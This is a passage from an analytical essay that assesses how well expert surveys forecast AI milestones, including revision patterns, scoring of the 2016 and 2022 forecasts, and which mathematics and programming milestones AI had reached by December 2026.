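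A researcher who underreacts would raise the estimate to only 45% when the system appears, then gradually to 56% over the next few years without further news. Anyone who knew of this habit could predict the later rises. A researcher who overreacts would raise the estimate too far, then gradually lower it. An analyst needs a long series of revisions to detect either habit, by checking whether each revision tends to continue or reverse the one before.

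The three surveys provide only two revisions. The formula applies to the probability of a fixed event, such as HLMI by 2047, not to the 50% year. Judging by the published 10% and 50% years, the aggregate chance of HLMI by 2047 was about 36% in 2016, 35% in 2022 and 50% in 2023. The first change is too small to tell whether the second continued or reversed it. Perhaps progress up to mid-2022 was roughly what researchers had expected, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 then surprised them. Or perhaps GPT-3 and its successors should already have changed their forecasts, and they revised them a year or more late.

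Metaculus users revised their forecasts in the first half of 2022, before the conference authors did, which slightly favors the second explanation. But they are a poor standard because they seem to have overreacted to GPT-3. The writer and psychiatrist Scott Alexander describes in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023) how they cut about 20 years from one of their forecast dates after the model came out, then put 15 of those years back "for approximately no reason".

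The same formula also implies how much a sound forecaster should expect to move in total. If someone starts at probability *p* and ends at 0% or 100% once the answer is known, the squares of all the revisions along the way should add up, on average, to

*p*(1 − *p*).

For a starting estimate of 36%, the squared revisions should add up to about 0.23 on average by 2047. The squares of the two published revisions add up to 0.01² + 0.15² ≈ 0.02, about a tenth of that, after about a quarter of the time from 2016 to 2047. So the 2023 jump was not implausibly large. The small total doesn't show that researchers revised too little either, because an average of many people's forecasts moves less than a typical individual's.

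### Dates that keep slipping

Alexander compared the median answers from 2016 and 2022 for all 32 milestones on the 2016 list. The typical date for a 50% chance of reaching a milestone moved three years later between the surveys. It would have moved six years later if researchers had named the same number of years from the present each time. He relates this to Platt's law, a joke that forecasters always put transformative AI about thirty years away, and suggests that respondents partly choose a wait that sounds reasonable for a hard problem.

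As with the HLMI date, the forecast date for a task is expected to move somewhat later while AI still can't do it. If the chance of AI learning to do the task were the same every year, moving the date a full six years later would be no mistake. The important question is whether researchers took account of the tasks that AI had learned to do in the meantime.

Researchers did revise some of their mathematics forecasts sharply. The median date for matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, moved from 2051 to 2027, and the date for proving publishable theorems moved from 2066 to 2037. Both changes came before ChatGPT.

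### The first two scorings

In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, Patrick Levermore judged which of the survey's 32 milestones AI had publicly reached by February 2023. He counted ten, with a 90% interval of 7 to 15, and estimated from the median answers that respondents had expected about nine. AI had moved faster than they expected in text generation and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics.

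Levermore also calculated a Brier score, the average of

(*p* − *o*)²,

where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Levermore first reported 0.19, then changed his judgment on two milestones and corrected the score to 0.21. In Levermore's corrected version, the score would have been 0.26 if respondents had made every wait 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had made every wait 1.5 times shorter. The overall pace they forecast was therefore about right.

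The score is weaker evidence that the 2016 respondents knew which tasks would come first. Ten of the 32 tasks (31%) were achieved, and a forecaster who gave every task a 31% chance would have scored 0.31 × 0.69 ≈ 0.21, the same as the respondents. The comparison is a little unfair to them, because that forecaster would have needed to know the overall success rate in advance. Levermore's method also rounds probabilities down between the points that respondents stated, which he thinks penalizes them. Even so, most of their accuracy came from predicting how many tasks would be achieved.

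Alexander scored the 2022 answers in June 2023 and found them much worse. By his count, AI had reached nine milestones, all before the respondents' 50% dates and eight before their 10% dates. He also found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which respondents expected AI to master tasks and the actual order.

All nine milestones reached by June 2023 came before their 50% dates, but this is partly an artifact. The earliest 50% date that Alexander lists for the 2022 survey is 2024, so any milestone reached by June 2023 was bound to be early. The eight milestones that arrived before their 10% dates are better evidence that the forecasts were too late. If respondents were well calibrated, about 10% of milestones, or three of 32, would arrive that early, but eight did so within a year. The eight were not independent, since ChatGPT alone accounted for five of the newly reached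 milestones, but the result is still poor.

Some of the eight or nine milestones had already been met when respondents forecast them in 2022. A program called Pluribus beat professional poker players in 2019, and three judges agreed that this met the milestone of playing well enough to win the World Series of Poker. The median respondent in 2022 put that milestone in 2027. By Alexander's dating, AI had also learned to sort unfamiliar images into groups and to write simple sorting programs by 2021, but respondents put both in 2025. Respondents hardly corrected the poker forecast in 2023. In Grace and colleagues' test of the fixed-probabilities answers, the expected wait for poker fell by about one year between 2022 and 2023, roughly the time between the surveys.

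Respondents may have assumed that a question about the future could not be about something AI had already done, and so imagined a harder task. Alexander checked this with the five milestones that ChatGPT reached within about four months of the 2022 survey. Those questions would not have seemed odd at the time, so this kind of misreading can't explain why the median respondent put the milestones four to ten years away.

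### What AI had done by December 2026

In 2017, Grace and colleagues pointed out that experts expected many milestones within a decade, which would make it possible to check how reliable their forecasts were. The 2016 respondents gave 20 of the 32 milestones at least a 50% chance within ten years, a period that ended in mid-2026. Nobody appears to have published a new scoring of the full list, but there is now enough evidence to judge several mathematical and programming milestones. The table gives the aggregate 50% year from the 2016 and 2023 surveys. The 2023 survey was the first to include the last four milestones.

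| Milestone | 50% year, 2016 | 50% year, 2023 | Reached by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the best Putnam entrants | 2050 | By 2033 | Yes, unless the exam's time limit counts |
| Routinely find and prove publishable theorems | About 2060 | 2045 | In part |
| Solve a famous open problem | Not asked | 2050 | Depends on how much people contributed |
| Fine-tune an open language model | Not asked | By 2028 | Almost certainly |
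| Find and patch a security flaw in popular software | Not asked | By 2033 | Very probably |
| Build a website that takes payments | Not asked | By 2028 | Very probably |

The Putnam result is the clearest. Axiom Math's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) describes how the startup's AxiomProver system solved all 12 problems from the December 2025 contest, writing its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. It finished eight within the exam time and, according to Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025*, the other four over the following days. ZenML's *Formal Verification and Verified AI for Mathematical Reasoning at Scale* (2025) gives the best human score as 110 out of 120. Eight complete solutions are worth 80 points, so AxiomProver would have fallen short of the best human under the contest's time limit. But the milestone's wording, "perform as well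 as the best human entrants," includes no time limit. By that standard, AI reached it about 24 years before the 2016 date and within two years of the 2022 median answer.

The theorem milestone is more demanding, since AI must both come up with theorems publishable in top journals and prove them "routinely and autonomously". By May 2026, five leading journals had accepted papers based on Axiom's proofs, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026). People wrote the papers, and researchers gave the system the problem statements. Axiom's results therefore meet the requirement to prove theorems but not the requirement to come up with them.

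In November 2026, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems that the questionnaire uses as examples of famous open problems. To meet the milestone, AI must be given a list of such problems and "solve one without more input from humans". If people suggested the approach or repaired the argument, AI has not yet met the milestone, but it is much closer than a 50% date of 2050 suggests. The 2023 respondents had also placed this milestone three years after HLMI, which shows how remote such a proof seemed to them. That order was consistent, because no human worker had solved these problems either.

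For the programming milestones, the best evidence comes from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reviewed several of them as of the end of 2025. One of these, RE-Bench, consists of machine-learning research problems, including fine-tuning the language model GPT-2. The best AI score rose from 0.61 at the end of 2024 to 1.13 a year later, where 1 is the level of human experts. That score is an average over several tasks, and the system starts from working code, whereas the fine-tuning milestone gives it only a one-sentence description. But the milestone requires only some improvement on a chosen measure, which is a low bar for a system that outperforms experts at related work.

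The security milestone requires AI to find and patch a flaw in an open-source project with more than 100,000 users. By the end of 2025, the best models solved 82% of the tasks in Cybench, a set of professional hacking-competition problems that test whether models can find weaknesses, and 80.9% of those in SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether they can fix real faults in Python software. A well-resourced lab could very probably have combined these skills within a year, which is enough to meet the survey's definition of "feasible".

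The payment-site milestone requires AI to build a site from a set of specifications, with "secure payment integration" and no further human input. Its wording includes no test, so respondents could decide for themselves how secure the site had to be. 80,000 Hours noted that models now finish software tasks that would take a professional a full day. They should therefore be able to build a basic working site, but this doesn't show that they can build one a bank would trust without human review.

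### Games and robots

The forecasts that proved too early were mostly for games and physical tasks. The 2016 respondents gave AI an even chance of beating the best human players at Angry Birds by 2019, and the median respondent gave it a 90% chance by 2023. Alexander reported in June 2023 that it had not happened. The 2016 respondents also expected AI to fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing store employee by 2022, but it still could not by June 2023. The 2023 respondents still expected both within ten years. For two other robot tasks, the 2016 respondents gave later dates, about 2024 for assembling any LEGO set and 2028 for beating the fastest runners over 5 km.

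The missed forecast for Angry Birds may not mean much. Respondents were asked to ignore whether a lab would choose to attempt a task, but their forecasts can only be checked against what labs did. Few well-funded labs have a reason to spend a year on Angry Birds. This explanation is weaker for laundry, since a robot that could do it would have obvious customers.

In 2016, respondents were too cautious about some language and mathematics tasks and too hopeful about some games and robotics tasks. These errors partly canceled out in Levermore's total.

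### How other forecasters did

Other groups have made forecasts that were easier to score. Epoch AI reviewed predictions for 2025 from 421 people surveyed by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress. Most had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. They were far more bullish than conference authors, and half expected HLMI by 2030.

| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
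|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
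| Americans who call technology the top US problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, with two almost exact, two too low and one too high. The revenue forecast was about half the actual figure, partly because the questionnaire gave an outdated starting value. Epoch AI puts the true value at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew about 4.8-fold. Even tripling the correct starting value gives only $19 billion.

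Even people who expected very fast progress underestimated one of its effects and overestimated how much the public would worry. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats from medium to high, which it did.

In the 2022 tournament described in Karger and colleagues' *Forecasting Existential Risks*, participants gave low odds to AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard in July 2024, and AI systems reached gold a year later. One question isn't enough to show a pattern, but the 2016 respondents' date for the Putnam competition was also too late.

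A more recent case comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly survey of experts. In spring 2026 it asked about a measure from METR, an organization that tests AI agents. The measure is the length of software tasks, in hours of human expert time, that the best model completes 80% of the time. It stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which scored 3.1 hours. Most of the growth forecast for the year had appeared in under three weeks, though that speed partly reflects when METR published the result.

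The experts' longer forecast is harder to defend. They gave a 50% chance of reaching eight hours by 2030. They expected the 1.2 doublings from 1.5 to 3.4 hours to take about eight months, but the next 1.2 doublings, from 3.4 to eight hours, to take at least three years. They may have had reasons to expect a slowdown, such as limits on money or computing power. But the pattern also fits people who follow the trend when forecasting the next few months and choose a comfortably distant date when forecasting further ahead, as Platt's law would suggest. The median superforecaster expected eight hours by 2028, which implies a much milder slowdown.

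### How strong the case for underreaction is

The best evidence that experts revised their forecasts too little is that respondents in 2022 were wrong about what AI could already do. If that is why they revised late, the problem was too little information rather than poor judgment, and the two call for different remedies. AI Impacts could tell them apart by asking respondents which milestones AI has already reached before asking when it will reach the rest.

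Feasibility is hard to judge, however, and the scorers disagree. Levermore's interval of 7 to 15 milestones is so wide that the 2016 respondents could have been either too hopeful or much too cautious. Alexander marked two tasks, transcribing speech and building a video from a new angle, as reached when he scored the 2016 answers and as not reached when he scored the 2022 answers. Labs may also have reached milestones in private, in which case the respondents were more cautious than the public record suggests.

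Early successes are also easier to score than failures, because a milestone that will be late can't be scored until its forecast date has passed. A striking early success may be less improbable than it looks. If experts gave AI a 50% chance of matching the best Putnam entrants by 2050, and the chance of success is the same every year, there was about an 18% chance of it happening by December 2025. On the same assumption, the 2023 survey's forecast for solving a famous open problem gives about an 8% chance by November 2026. With 39 milestones on the 2023 list, a few such surprises should happen even if every forecast was sound. Only scoring the whole list, including the less striking and unfinished milestones, could show whether there have been too many.

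Accuracy on near-term milestones may not carry over to HLMI either. Levermore found no evidence on whether people who forecast well over a few years also forecast well over decades. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 and people who expected it later did about equally well on the 2025 questions. At least one group must be wrong about when HLMI will arrive, but a year of scored forecasts could not show which.

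Grace and colleagues also doubt their respondents' accuracy because individual answers to most questions differ so widely that few can be close to the truth. The average of many noisy guesses can still be accurate, as it was for the number of milestones reached by 2023, but averaging can't correct an error that most respondents share, such as one caused by not having tried the latest language models.

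HLMI also requires machines to do every task, so its date depends on the tasks they master last. Early success in mathematics and programming would bring it closer mainly if AI systems could then speed up research in other areas, including robotics. A researcher who underestimated language models and overestimated robots could have been wrong about most of the milestones and still have given a reasonable date for HLMI.
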